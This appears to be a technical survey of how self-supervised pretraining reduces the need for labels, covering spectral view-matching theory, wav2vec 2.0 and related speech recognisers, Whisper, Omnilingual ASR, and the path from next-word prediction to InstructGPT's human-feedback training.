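Comparing features fairly requires rescaling each one to have an average of zero and a variance of one over all views. A feature's *stability* is then the average product of its values on two views of the same photograph. A feature that never changes between views has a stability of 1, and one whose two values are unrelated has a stability of 0.

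Luthra and colleagues analyse a version of view matching in which training maximises the total stability of the encoder's *r* features. Each feature must have a variance of one and be uncorrelated with the others, a condition called *whitening*. Whitening rules out collapse, since a constant has no variance, and it stops the encoder from storing one very stable feature *r* times. Luthra and colleagues prove that the best possible encoder keeps the *r* most stable features, or *r* mixtures of them that carry the same information, regardless of the labels. This is a *spectral* account, because these features are the leading eigenfunctions of an operator that averages a function of one view over the other views of the same photograph.

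A toy case shows how a task can get lost. Suppose every picture shows a circle or a square, in red or blue, and all four combinations are equally common. Each view preserves the shape, but half the time it redraws the colour at random. Shape is +1 for a circle and −1 for a square, and colour is +1 for red and −1 for blue.

The shape is the same in both views, so its stability is 1. Both views keep the original colour only a quarter of the time. Otherwise, at least one view has a random colour, so the product of the two colour codes averages zero. The stability of colour is therefore 0.25.

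If the encoder has room for only one feature, it could mix shape and colour as *a* × shape + *b* × colour, with *a*² + *b*² = 1. The stability of this mixture is *a*² + 0.25*b*², which is highest when *a* is 1 and *b* is 0. The encoder therefore keeps only shape, even though each view still shows the original colour three times out of four.

If the encoder has room for two features, colour ties for second place with a feature that is +1 for red circles and blue squares and −1 for the rest. Both have a stability of 0.25. The theorem assumes no tie at the cut-off, so it does not determine which of the two the encoder would keep.

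SimCLR distorts colour less drastically than this random redraw does, and its encoder can hold far more features, so some colour information could well survive.

### How much of a task survives

Luthra and colleagues measure how well a task survives by a number *B* between 0 and 1. For a task with two equally common classes, coded as +1 and −1, *B* is the share of the label's variance that a weighted sum of the encoder's features can predict. If the features are whitened, *B* equals the sum of their squared correlations with the label. In the toy case with one feature, *B* is 1 for shape and 0 for colour. For an ideal encoder, a task therefore survives to the extent that its label depends on the *r* most stable features.

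*B* also reflects the shape of the clusters. Suppose there are ten features and *B* is 0.95. Along the line between the two class centres, the variances of the classes add up to less than 3 per cent of the squared distance between the centres. Over all ten directions, they add up to nearly five times that squared distance. So the classes look more like two thin sheets facing each other than two tight balls. Photographs within a class can differ a great deal, but only in directions that don't matter for the task.

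The number of labels comes in through a simple classifier. It averages the representations of *m* labelled examples from each class and assigns a new example to the nearer average. Luthra and colleagues prove that its expected error is at most

(1 − *B*) + (*r* − *B*)/*m* + (1 − *B*)/(1 − *B* + 2*mB*).

The first term comes from the part of the label that the features cannot predict. The other two come from estimating the class averages from a limited number of examples.

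With 10 features, *B* = 0.95 and 100 labels per class, the three terms of the bound are 0.05, 0.0905 and 0.0003, so the error is at most about 14 per cent. With 1,000 labels per class the bound falls to 5.9 per cent, but adding more labels cannot bring it below 5 per cent. The actual error can be much lower, because the bound has to hold for every data set with the same *B*.

Keeping more features can only raise *B*, but it also raises the second term. With 100 features, the same *B* and 100 labels per class, that term alone is 0.99, which makes the bound useless. An encoder that keeps many features therefore needs more labels for each task, at least with this classifier.

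The constant first term may also help explain why the savings in earlier experiments shrank as labels accumulated. More labels cannot restore information that a frozen encoder has discarded, but a network trained from scratch can keep learning from them, as can a pretrained network that is fine-tuned.

### The test on celebrity faces

CelebA contains 202,599 photographs of 10,177 celebrities, with yes-or-no labels for 40 attributes. Luthra and colleagues treated each attribute as a separate task and left out photographs until yes and no labels were equally common.

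They trained two ResNet-50 encoders on the faces without labels, one with W-MSE, which enforces whitening, and the other with VICReg, which only penalises departures from it. They also used three encoders that other researchers had pretrained on ImageNet: another VICReg network, one trained with a similar method called Barlow Twins, and I-JEPA, a large transformer that learns by predicting the representations of hidden patches. Encoders with random weights served as a control.

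The experiment used pairs of altered photographs to rank the directions in each encoder's representation by stability. It then used the labels to measure *B* with increasing numbers of these directions. The best-preserved attributes came close to *B* = 1 with a moderate number of directions, while the average over all 40 stayed lower. The pretrained encoders beat the random ones over a broad range of sizes, so the architecture alone does not explain the result.

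The most informative test compared *B* for an encoder's full representation with *B* for its stable part alone. Luthra and colleagues dropped every direction whose stability was less than a thousandth of the highest. That left 763 of 2,048 directions for the ImageNet VICReg encoder, 806 of 2,048 for Barlow Twins and 263 of 1,280 for I-JEPA. The median change in *B* was still below 0.05, so most of these encoders' information about the faces was in the stable part. Close agreement was expected for the encoders trained on faces because the cut removed little that mattered, with VICReg keeping 2,046 of its 2,048 directions.

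In another test, *B* measured on one half of the training photographs predicted the spread of the classes on the other half very closely, over more than two orders of magnitude. This agreement mostly shows that both halves were large enough to give accurate estimates, because the formula linking *B* to the spread is an identity that holds for any whitened features and balanced labels, including random ones.

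The error of the nearest-average classifier fell as *B* rose and stayed below the bound in every case. For telling men from women with the W-MSE encoder, the bounds were:

| Labels per class | Upper bound on the error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 49.0% |
| 5 | 25.3% |
| 10 | 22.3% |
| 100 | 19.0% |
| 500 | 16.1% |

Guessing gives an error of 50 per cent, so the bound for one label is barely informative. It is still an improvement on three earlier bounds, which all exceeded 200 per cent with 500 labels per class. However, those bounds used all the features, while Luthra and colleagues chose the best number of features for each row.

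They also looked at 1,646 combinations of three attributes. Attributes with a high *B* tended to lie along nearly perpendicular directions, so a probe for one picks up little of the others. A single representation can therefore serve many tasks, provided those tasks survive the requirement that two views agree.

Luthra and colleagues introduce their theory with a hypothetical encoder that can tell whether a person is smiling but not what colour their hair is, because it trained on faces with altered colours. The experiment does not test this, since both face encoders trained with the same colour changes. Comparing them with otherwise identical encoders trained without those changes would show whether making a feature less stable removes an encoder's ability to do the tasks that depend on it.

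The theorem also assumes unlimited unlabelled data and a perfectly trained encoder, conditions that real training only approximates. Luthra and colleagues show that simplified versions of VICReg, Barlow Twins and prediction methods such as I-JEPA select the same features, but they leave finite data and imperfect training as open problems. Their main results cover only two classes of equal size, which excludes tasks such as spotting a rare disease.

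### Views that never overlap

SimCLR prevents collapse with negatives instead of whitening. *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss* (HaoChen, Wei and colleagues, 2021) analyses a close relative of SimCLR's loss and reaches a similar conclusion. It describes a graph in which every possible view is a point, and two views are connected more strongly the more often one photograph produces both. Minimising the spectral contrastive loss gives features that divide this graph where its connections are weakest. Two dogs may look nothing alike, but a chain of intermediate dogs can connect them. If few connections run from dogs to teapots, a linear probe can separate dogs from teapots.

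Lee and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for view matching without negatives. Apart from constants, the error is at most α/(1 − λ) plus a term that shrinks with more labels. Here α is the error of the best possible classifier that sees only one view, and for two classes λ is the stability of the second most stable feature. If α is 0.01 and λ is 0.9, the first term is 0.1. If λ is 0.99, the term is 1, so the guarantee is worthless. A λ near 1 means that the views fall into more separate groups than there are classes, for example one group for each breed of dog.

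Real photographs may well be in that position. Two different photographs almost never produce the same crop, so a graph built from a real collection has almost no connections between photographs. Esser and colleagues point out that nobody has shown that the graph from a finite collection is close to the ideal one, and they know of no tight error bounds from this approach.

Saunshi, Ash and colleagues (2022) go further in *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases*. They argue that a theory that considers only the views and the loss cannot explain the success of contrastive learning. If every view reveals which photograph it came from, an encoder that can compute any function could give each photograph its own arbitrary code. The two views of a photograph would match perfectly and different photographs would have different codes, but the codes would be unrelated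 to what is in the picture. In the terms used by Luthra and colleagues, every property of a photograph would have a stability of 1, so the properties would tie as in the toy case, but on a huge scale.

Real encoders don't end up like this, presumably because it is easier for a convolutional network to give similar-looking dogs similar codes than to memorise a random code for each. That tendency comes from the network's inductive bias, not from the data or the pretext task. Saunshi and colleagues support the argument with experiments on images and text, where downstream accuracy varied widely between architectures and training methods even though the augmentations were the same and the contrastive losses were similar. SimCLR's results also support it, since changing the similarity measure improved the matching but made the representation worse. The argument is related to more general impossibility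 results about what unlabelled data can determine.

The CelebA experiment does not answer this objection, because Luthra and colleagues looked for stable directions among features that trained networks already computed. The biases of those networks had therefore already shaped the candidates. The results show that the stable part of a trained encoder carries most of its information about the tasks, but not that stability alone would have led an unrestricted encoder to the same features.

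### More views and more pretraining data

Two other results from 2026 concern how much unlabelled data pretraining needs and what more of it adds. *An Analysis of Self-Supervised Pre-Training with Dependent Samples* (Fleissner, Ghoshdastidar and Kpotufe, 2026) studies the number of views per photograph. In practice, developers use many views of each photograph, and these views are not independent of one another. Most earlier proofs avoid this difficulty by assuming a small fixed number of views, often two. The paper compares two ways of estimating the stable features. One pools all the views of all the photographs. The other divides the photographs into groups and applies a different alteration to each group, so that no photograph appears twice.

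The guarantee for pooling is never worse than the one for separate groups. For some common alterations, such as masking pixels or adding noise, it also improves faster as the number of views grows. But with too many kinds of alteration, there may be no useful feature that all of them preserve, for example if together they mask every pixel. The proofs cover shallow networks and do not extend to next-word prediction.

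In *Provable Target Sample Complexity Improvements as Pre-Trained Models Scale*, Fukuchi, Hataya and Matsui (2026) ask why larger pretrained models need fewer labels. Many earlier bounds have the form *M*^(−α) + *n*^(−β), where *M* is the amount of pretraining data, *n* is the number of labels, and α and β are positive constants. In these bounds, more pretraining data reduces the first term but does not make each label more useful.

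Fukuchi and colleagues get a better rate by assuming that a small *adapter*, inserted between two parts of the pretrained model, is enough for the new task. For example, a model that recognises beds in photographs might need only a simple transformation of its features to recognise them in clip art. If the adapter can be simpler when the model has seen more data, the exponent on *n* improves with *M*. Halving the error takes four times as many labels when the error falls as *n*^(−1/2), but only twice as many when it falls as *n*^(−1).

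In experiments by Fukuchi and colleagues, larger pretrained models worked with shallower adapters, both in fine-tuning convolutional networks and in connecting language models to images. The theorem does not explain why adapters should get simpler. Their argument applies equally to models pretrained with labels.

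## wav2vec 2.0: speech recognition from ten minutes of transcripts

In speech recognition the labels are transcripts, and most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages have few or none. wav2vec 2.0, a method from Facebook AI (now Meta AI), learns mainly from untranscribed recordings. In *wav2vec 2.0*, Baevski, Zhou and colleagues (2020) pretrained a network on 53,200 hours of English audiobooks and fine-tuned it on 48 transcribed recordings totalling ten minutes. The system got 4.8 per cent of the words wrong on clear recordings and 8.2 per cent on harder ones. But it also relied on a language model trained on a large collection of text, without which it got about 40 per cent of the words wrong.

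### From a sound wave to sound units

Pretraining works as follows:

1. A convolutional network turns the sound wave into a list of numbers, or *frame*, every 20 milliseconds. Each frame covers 25 milliseconds, much less than a typical speech sound.
2. The program hides about half of the frames, in stretches that average 0.3 seconds.
3. A transformer processes the whole recording, gaps included, and produces a new list of numbers for every position.
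4. Meanwhile, a *quantiser* replaces each original frame with a sound unit from a learned inventory. It picks one entry from each of two tables of 320, which allows 102,400 combinations.
5. For each hidden frame, the transformer's output has to be more similar to the true unit than to 100 distractors, which are units from other hidden frames of the same recording.

The loss has the same form as SimCLR's, with the distractors as negatives. An extra term encourages the quantiser to use all its entries about equally often.

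Several of these choices block shortcuts. Because the distractors come from the same recording, the network cannot identify the right answer from the speaker's voice alone. The quantiser also discards detail. When Baevski and colleagues used the original frames as targets instead of units, the network picked the right one 78 per cent of the time, up from 62, but its word error after fine-tuning rose from 8.0 to 8.6 per cent. They attribute this to traces of the speaker and background noise in the original frames, which make matching easier without helping recognition. Hiding single frames instead of longer stretches also made the task too easy, and recognition got worse.

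For fine-tuning, the researchers added a layer that scores every letter at every frame. A transcript does not show when each letter was spoken, so they used connectionist temporal classification (CTC). Each frame yields a letter or a blank, and the program merges repeated letters and then deletes the blanks, so that "cc-aa-t", where "-" is a blank, becomes "cat". Training raises the total probability of all the sequences that reduce to the correct transcript.

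### Error rates from ten minutes to 960 hours

The table gives the *word error rate*, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words as a percentage of the words spoken. Each cell shows the rate for clear recordings first and for harder ones second. All rows use the same network, with 317 million parameters.

| Transcripts | Unlabelled audio | Without language model | With language model |
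|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 960 hours | 43.5 / 45.3 | 6.8 / 10.8 |
| 10 minutes | 53,200 hours | 40.2 / 38.7 | 4.8 / 8.2 |
| 1 hour | 53,200 hours | 17.2 / 20.3 | 2.9 / 5.8 |
| 10 hours | 53,200 hours | 6.3 / 10.0 | 2.6 / 4.9 |
| 100 hours | 53,200 hours | 3.1 / 6.3 | 2.0 / 4.0 |
| 960 hours | 53,200 hours | 2.2 / 4.5 | 1.8 / 3.3 |
| 960 hours | 960 hours | 2.8 / 6.3 | 2.0 / 4.1 |
| 960 hours | None | 3.0 / 7.7 | 2.1 / 4.6 |

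Without a language model, the pretrained network did about as well with 100 hours of transcripts as the same network trained from scratch on 960 hours. It was slightly worse on clear recordings and better on hard ones. The saving *U* at 100 hours is therefore roughly 960/100 − 1, or 8.6, by Newell and Deng's formula. The saving at ten minutes is unknown, because the only network trained from scratch used all 960 hours.

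Unlike SimCLR's ResNet-50, the network still benefited from pretraining when it had every transcript. Pretraining on the same 960 hours of audio cut the error on the hard recordings from 7.7 to 6.3 per cent, and pretraining on the larger collection cut it to 4.5. All the training and test audio came from audiobooks, so these figures are weak evidence of how well the method would work on phone calls or meetings.

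### What the language model contributed

A language model estimates how likely a sequence of words is. The recogniser searches for a sentence that fits both the letter scores and these estimates. With ten minutes of transcripts, adding a language model removed 88 per cent of the errors on clear recordings. Even a simpler model, which counts sequences of up to four words, cut the error rate from 40.2 to 6.6 per cent. With 960 hours of transcripts, the better of the two models lowered it only from 2.2 to 1.8 per cent.

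Text helps so much because the network largely got the sounds right but misspelled words, and a language model can replace a misspelling with a real word that sounds similar. When trained on ten minutes of transcripts, the network often wrote "wil" for "will", "coud" for "could" and "litle" for "little". With an hour of transcripts it still wrote "fud" for "food", and with ten hours it wrote "feeby" for "Phoebe".

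The ten-minute system learned sounds from audio, a rough link between sounds and letters from transcripts, and words from text. Baevski and colleagues also used a separate set of transcribed recordings to decide how much weight to give the language model, so the count of ten minutes is a little low.

### Why audio reveals sounds but not spelling

To see what the sound units represented, Baevski and colleagues compared them with phonemes that people had marked in a small collection of recordings. A *phoneme* is a sound that distinguishes one word from another, such as the first sound in "cat". Many units occurred mostly with one phoneme, although the network had never trained on a transcript.

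This makes sense because identifying phonemes helps the model predict hidden frames, which is its pretext task. The same few dozen phonemes recur in every speaker's words, and the surrounding sounds limit which one can fill a gap. The ability to identify phonemes may extend to new sounds, since *Pretrained self-supervised speech models can recognize unseen consonants* (2026) reports success with consonants missing from training.

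However, a model cannot learn spelling from any amount of audio alone, because spelling is a convention that the sound wave does not contain. If English speakers agreed to write "f" for every "ph", old audiobooks would sound the same and pretraining on them would produce the same encoder, but the correct transcripts would be different.

In *Omnilingual ASR*, Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues (2025) trained a speech recogniser on transcripts in many languages but left out German, so it had to guess German spelling. It wrote "was kommt als nächstes" ("what comes next") as "vas comt als nekstes". A version that also received a few transcribed German examples got every word right except "kommt", which it spelled with a single "m".

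### Recognition from unpaired audio and text

*Unsupervised Speech Recognition* (Baevski, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) showed that a speech recognition system can be trained without text that matches the audio. Its method, wav2vec-U, uses recordings and unrelated written sentences in the same language. This resembles breaking a substitution cipher, where a codebreaker works out which letter each symbol stands for from the patterns the symbols form.

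The program first groups the frozen wav2vec 2.0 representations into 128 clusters and cuts each recording wherever the cluster changes. It also uses pronunciation tools to convert the sentences into phonemes. A small network called the generator then assigns a phoneme to each piece of audio, while a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the generator's sequences from those made from real sentences. The generator learns to produce sequences that the discriminator cannot tell from real ones.

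This works only if the pieces of audio are already close to phonemes, a requirement that the survey *Self-Supervised Speech Representation Learning* (2022) also stresses. When Baevski and colleagues left out the clustering, training failed every time.

On the hard audiobook recordings, the word error rate was 18.0 per cent. A stronger language model and self-training on the recogniser's own transcripts reduced it to 5.9 per cent. A leading system from 2019 had reached 5.8 per cent with 960 hours of transcribed audio. The matching step worked as well with 9.6 hours of audio and 3,000 sentences as with far more data, although the encoder had been pretrained on 53,200 hours of audio.

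But wav2vec-U needs pronunciation tools as well as audio and text to link sounds to spelling. For English, these tools include a dictionary that people compiled, and many languages have no such tools. The method was also less accurate outside English. Its average error rate on six European languages was 18.6 per cent, compared with 10.0 per cent for systems trained on transcripts. On Swahili, it was 32.2 per cent, compared with 27.4 per cent.

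### Whisper and the case for cheap labels

OpenAI's Whisper does not use self-supervised pretraining. For *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) collected 680,000 hours of audio that already had transcripts on the web. Many transcripts were incomplete or poorly aligned with the audio, and the team filtered out the worst, including those produced by other speech recognisers. The remaining transcripts are still labels, but people had written them for other purposes, as they do photo captions, so they cost OpenAI little.

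Radford and colleagues compared Whisper with a wav2vec 2.0 network fine-tuned on audiobooks and used without a language model. Both had a word error rate of 2.7 per cent on clear audiobook recordings. On 13 other English test sets, including phone calls and meetings, Whisper's average word error rate was 12.8 per cent, compared with 29.3 per cent for wav2vec 2.0.

They argue that pretraining on audio alone produces a good encoder but not an equally good *decoder*, the part that turns representations into text. Somebody then has to fine-tune the system for each use, and it may learn patterns in the fine-tuning data that don't hold for other data. Training on web transcripts improves both parts at once, on many kinds of speech. The survey *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025) similarly suggests that large and varied data can replace carefully designed training objectives.

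This comparison strongly supports using easily obtained labels where they exist. But it does not show that self-supervised pretraining is useless, because the wav2vec 2.0 network had learned only from audiobook transcripts, and fine-tuning it on more varied speech might have closed much of the gap.

Ready-made transcripts are also scarce in most languages. Only 117,000 hours of Whisper's training audio covered the 96 languages other than English, and halving its error rate in a language took 16 times as much transcribed audio in that language. On VoxPopuli, a multilingual test set with roughly 100 hours of training transcripts per language, Whisper's error rate was 13.6 per cent, while XLS-R, a self-supervised model fine-tuned on those transcripts, reached 10.6 per cent. On another test set, with only ten hours per language, Whisper did better, with an error rate of 7.3 per cent against XLS-R's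 10.9.

### Omnilingual ASR: 1,600 languages

Meta's Omnilingual ASR, released in November 2025, combines wav2vec 2.0 pretraining with a large collection of transcripts. Its largest encoder has 6.5 billion parameters. Keren and colleagues pretrained it on 3.84 million hours of speech in 1,239 identified languages and another 460,000 hours in unidentified languages. They then fine-tuned it on more than 120,000 transcribed hours. The system covers over 1,600 languages, including more than 500 that no speech recogniser had covered before.

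Its accuracy depends heavily on how much transcribed speech each language has. The table gives the *character error rate*, which counts wrong characters rather than wrong words. If words average five letters, a rate of 10 per cent can mean an error in every second word.

| Transcribed hours in the language | Languages | Average character error rate | Languages below 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50 | 249 | 3.1% | 236 |
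| 10 to 50 | 881 | Under 5% | 841 |
| Less than 10 | 546 | 18.0% | 195 |

Ten hours of transcripts is therefore often enough, but that is sixty times the ten minutes in wav2vec 2.0's headline result. The amount needed also varies. When fine-tuned for a single language, a mid-sized model had an error rate of 1.8 per cent on Upper Sorbian with 9.1 hours of transcripts, but 29.1 per cent on Eloyi, a Nigerian language, with 7.6 hours. Differences in the recordings may explain part of that gap.

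More unlabelled audio did help. Keren and colleagues fine-tuned several encoders of the same size on the same transcripts. On their newly collected recordings, an encoder pretrained on 436,000 hours in 128 languages had a character error rate of 30.3 per cent, compared with 26.4 per cent for one pretrained on the full 4.3 million hours. The comparison includes no network trained from scratch, so it does not show how much pretraining contributed in total.

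Transcripts made a larger difference. Meta had paid native speakers to record about ten hours in each of several hundred languages and had funded volunteer recordings. When Keren and colleagues fine-tuned without any of this material, the error on the languages it added was 47.0 per cent. Including it cut the error to 22.6 per cent. Even these transcripts were hard to get, because some speakers were not used to writing their language and many languages have no standard spelling.

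Omnilingual ASR also beat a later version of Whisper on 65 of the 81 languages that both cover in the FLEURS test set, with an average character error rate of 5.6 per cent against 22.6. But unlike Whisper, it had been trained on other recordings from FLEURS. When Keren and colleagues removed FLEURS from the training data of a smaller model, its error rose from 12.0 to 21.0 per cent. Much of the lead over Whisper may therefore come from training on recordings in the same style as the test's.

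One version can transcribe languages that have no training set, without further training, if it is given a few transcribed examples along with the recording. With ten examples, its character error rate was 14.4 per cent on 32 languages left out of fine-tuning, compared with 26.3 per cent for the best model without examples. VentureBeat reported that this extends potential coverage to more than 5,400 languages, but an average of one wrong character in seven is too many for most uses.

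Researchers still disagree about whether one model should serve every language. *BuzzASR* (2026) presents more than a hundred recognisers, each for a single language, while *MoLGE* (2026) keeps one multilingual system and gives groups of languages their own specialised parts.

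## Next-word prediction: which labels it replaced and which came back

Wav2vec 2.0 could not learn to spell from recordings alone. Text can teach a model more, because people have already written down many of the answers that developers would otherwise have to buy as labels. In 2018 a model pretrained on Wikipedia learned to classify film reviews from 100 labelled examples, and by 2020 a much larger model could attempt many tasks from a few examples in its prompt. But these models did not reliably follow instructions or respond truthfully, so developers went back to paying people for answers.

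### Predicting the next word or a hidden one

A language model gives a probability to every word that could come next in a text. (Its units are really *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words.) For a text of *T* words, the loss is

ℓ = −(1/*T*) Σ ln P(word *t* | all the words before it).

The sum runs over the positions *t* in the text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose the model gives "really" a probability of 0.02 after "I", "like" a probability of 0.3 after "I really", and "chocolate" a probability of 0.01 after "I really like". The negative logarithms are 3.91, 1.20 and 4.61, and the loss is their average, 3.24. Raising *e* to that power gives the *perplexity*, about 25.5. On average, the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice between 25 or 26 equally likely words.

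*Masked-word prediction* uses the text on both sides of a hidden word to predict it. To fill the gap in "I really ___ chocolate", the model can use "chocolate" as well as "I really". The loss is the same average, taken over the hidden words only. In *BERT* (2018), Devlin, Chang and colleagues trained the BERT model on text with 15 per cent of the tokens selected for prediction.

Seeing the text on both sides of a word helps a model classify a finished text. A version of BERT that read only from left to right scored 77.5 per cent at recognising paraphrases, compared with 86.5 per cent for the version that saw both sides. But with next-word prediction, every word in the text serves as a target, and the trained model can write by repeatedly choosing the next word.

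### From 100 labelled reviews to examples in a prompt

Howard and Ruder (2018), in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, showed how few labels a text classifier could need. Their method, ULMFiT, pretrains a next-word predictor on 28,595 Wikipedia articles, continues the same training on text from the downstream task, and then adds a classifier and fine-tunes with labels.

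In classifying IMDb film reviews as positive or negative, ULMFiT with 100 labels matched a network trained from scratch on ten times as many. When it also trained on 50,000 unlabelled reviews in the second stage, it matched a network trained from scratch on 100 times as many labels. By Newell and Deng's formula, the saving *U*(100) rose from 9 to 99. Wikipedia therefore supplied only part of the benefit, and the unlabelled reviews supplied much more.

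Earlier attempts had failed mostly in fine-tuning. Howard and Ruder report that a 2015 method overfitted even with 10,000 labels and needed millions of documents from the same field. Fine-tuning too aggressively erases what the model learned in pretraining, while fine-tuning too cautiously takes so long that the model overfits. ULMFiT retrains the last layer first, then starts retraining the earlier layers one at a time. It also changes each layer 2.6 times more slowly than the layer above it.

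Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues presented GPT-1 in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* (2018). It replaced ULMFiT's older kind of network with a transformer and was pretrained on about 7,000 unpublished books. Its average score over eight language tasks was 74.7 with pretraining and 59.9 without it, using the same labels. BERT improved on GPT-1 most visibly where labels were scarce. On a task with about 2,500 labelled examples, which was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, GPT-1 scored 56.0 per cent, not far above guessing, and the larger BERT model scored 70.1 per cent.

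These models still needed a separate round of fine-tuning for each task. GPT-3, a next-word predictor with 175 billion parameters, could do without it. In *few-shot prompting*, a user puts some solved examples into the prompt, followed by a new case, and the model continues the text with its parameters unchanged. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown, Mann and colleagues tested GPT-3 this way on SuperGLUE, a set of reading and reasoning tasks. With 32 examples per task, it scored 71.8, compared with 69.0 for a BERT model fine-tuned on about 125,000 examples. The best fine-tuned system scored 89.0, so training on labels still improved results considerably.

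Counting only the examples in the prompt understates how many labels were used. Perez, Kiela and Cho (*True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, 2021) pointed out that researchers often chose their prompts by testing them on many more labelled examples. When researchers could use only the few examples to choose a prompt, accuracy dropped.

However, the labels in a prompt sometimes had little effect on accuracy. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Min, Lyu and colleagues replaced the correct labels in prompts with random ones, and accuracy barely fell across twelve models, including GPT-3. The examples seem to have shown the models mainly what kind of text to expect and which answers were allowed. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023), Wei, Wei and colleagues found that large models do follow reversed labels in a prompt, so the 2022 result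 does not extend to every model.

Few developers in 2026 would train a sentiment classifier from scratch, and current models can do such tasks when given a plain instruction.

### Why completing text covers so many tasks

Matching views can make an encoder drop features that a later task needs, but predicting text makes a model drop far fewer. A model can better predict the last word of "The capital of Kenya is Nairobi" if it has stored the fact, and it can better continue a French translation of an English paragraph if it can translate.

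Such passages are common enough to matter. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), who built GPT-2, found sentences in its English training text that quoted a French phrase and then translated it. They also got the model to summarise articles by adding "TL;DR:", which people on web forums write before a summary. The summaries were poor, but removing the cue made them worse. GPT-2 also answered questions about a passage roughly as well as three of four baseline systems trained on more than 127,000 labelled questions.

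A classification task can similarly be written as a sentence to complete. To classify film reviews without training on labelled ones, the GPT-1 team added the word "very" to the end of each review and checked whether the model gave a higher probability to "positive" or "negative" as the next word.

In *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020) call a task *natural* if a linear classifier could solve it using only the true probabilities of the next word. They prove that if a language model's loss is within ε of the lowest possible loss, a linear classifier using the model's own probabilities can solve the task with extra error proportional to √ε.

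Suppose a classifier uses a language model's next-word probabilities to tell whether a film review is positive or negative. After a positive review and the words "This film is", the true probability of "wonderful" is 0.030 and that of "terrible" is 0.005, and after a negative review these are swapped. Subtracting the probability of "terrible" from that of "wonderful" gives 0.025 or −0.025. Multiplying this by 40 gives a score of +1 or −1, so the classifier needs weights of size *B* = 40. If the model's loss is within ε of the lowest possible, a standard inequality implies that its probabilities differ from the true ones, summed over all words, by at most √(2ε) on average. The score is therefore off by at most *B*√(2ε) on average.

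First, the task has to be natural, with weights that are not too large. Adding a prompt such as "This film is" can help, since it makes the words that indicate the label more likely to come next. Second, reviews like these have to be common enough in the training text. If they make up only a fraction γ of it, the loss on them could be 1/γ times as far from the optimum, and the bound becomes *B*√(2ε/γ). To extend the result from the full vocabulary to the shorter representation inside the network, Saunshi, Malladi and Arora also assume that words with similar representations can be given similar weights.

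A classifier that used GPT-2's probabilities for at most a few dozen relevant words did well on several tasks, which supports the basic idea. The theorem's numerical guarantee is much weaker. In the example with *B* = 40, keeping the extra error below 0.1 would require ε to be about 0.000003, even if the model had trained only on reviews. Real models are unlikely to get that close to the best possible predictions, so the theorem shows why next-word prediction is useful for these tasks more than it explains how well models do on them.

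Some failures of early models fit the naturalness condition. GPT-3 scored 49.4 per cent, no better than guessing, on a test of whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. People seldom write two unrelated sentences and then state whether a word means the same in both, so ordinary next-word probabilities may not have contained the answer in an accessible form.

### Pretraining on the task's own text

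Pretraining could help because the outside text contains facts and words missing from the labelled examples, or because the pretext task itself helps, even on text the developer already has. Krishna, Garg and colleagues (2022) separated these two explanations in *Downstream Datasets Make Surprisingly Good Pretraining Corpora*. For each of ten classification datasets, they pretrained a model on the texts without the labels, then fine-tuned it on the same texts with the labels.

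This *self-pretraining* used 10 to 500 times less text than the usual collection of books and Wikipedia articles. It beat standard pretraining on seven of the ten datasets with one kind of model, and on five with another. Models pretrained this way also often did well on other tasks. On question answering and tests of common sense, self-pretraining often recovered more than half of the gain from standard pretraining, but not all of it.

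Amos, Berant and Gupta (2023) found something similar in *Never Train from Scratch*, using tasks where outside text is mostly irrelevant, such as deciding whether a path connects two dots in a picture that the network reads pixel by pixel. Transformers trained only on the labels had done far worse on these tasks than a newer design called S4, and researchers had blamed the architecture. After pretraining on the tasks' own inputs, ordinary transformers matched S4. On a version of the path task with 65,536 pixels per picture, pretraining also raised the best score among S4 and related designs by 20 percentage points. Mupparapu, Krishnamurthy and Puduppully (2025) report in *Improving Genomic Models via Task-Specific Self-Pretraining* that masked prediction on a task's own inputs can also improve models of DNA.

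So comparing a pretrained model with one trained from scratch overstates the value of outside data, since pretraining without it gives part of the gain. One likely reason for this gain is that predicting the parts of a long input gives the network many more targets than the input's label does. However, Krishna and colleagues had large datasets. Someone with only 100 reviews and no other text would gain little from pretraining on them, and ULMFiT's Wikipedia articles helped in that situation.

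Outside text also matters more when the questions are broad. A classifier for news topics can learn most of what it needs from news stories, but a model that must answer questions on any subject depends on what its training text contained. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small language models with every combination of the public training recipes and text collections of 2019 to 2025, and scored them on ten tests, most of them multiple-choice. Better text had the same effect as a 12-fold increase in computation, and better recipes the same effect as a 3.7-fold increase.

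### What prediction did not supply

A model with low loss gives high probability to what people would write, which can differ from what a user wants. When OpenAI asked GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, the model continued with similar requests, such as explaining gravity to a six-year-old. That continuation is plausible because lists of exercises look like this. Similarly, a common misconception can be a more probable answer to a question than the truth.

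This resembles the spelling problem in speech recognition. Text contains helpful answers, but the prediction loss doesn't train the model to always produce that kind of text, so somebody has to specify that it should.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues did so with about 40 contractors and called the resulting models InstructGPT.

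| Stage | What the contractors supplied | Training prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on demonstrations | A written answer to each prompt | About 13,000 |
| Training a reward model | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers to each prompt | About 33,000 |
| Reinforcement learning | No new answers or rankings | About 31,000 |

The reward model is a network that gives each answer a score. If answers A and B have scores *a* and *b*, it predicts that people prefer A with probability

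P(A preferred) = 1/(1 + e^(*b* − *a*)).

If one answer scores a point higher than another, the reward model gives a 73 per cent probability that a contractor would prefer it. Training adjusts the scores to make the contractors' actual choices as probable as possible. Ranking four answers yields six pairs and ranking nine yields 36, so 33,000 prompts gave between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. In the last stage, the language model writes answers, and training raises the probability of those with high scores. An answer can score highly because of a mistake in the reward model, so a penalty keeps the language model from drifting too far from the version trained on demonstrations.

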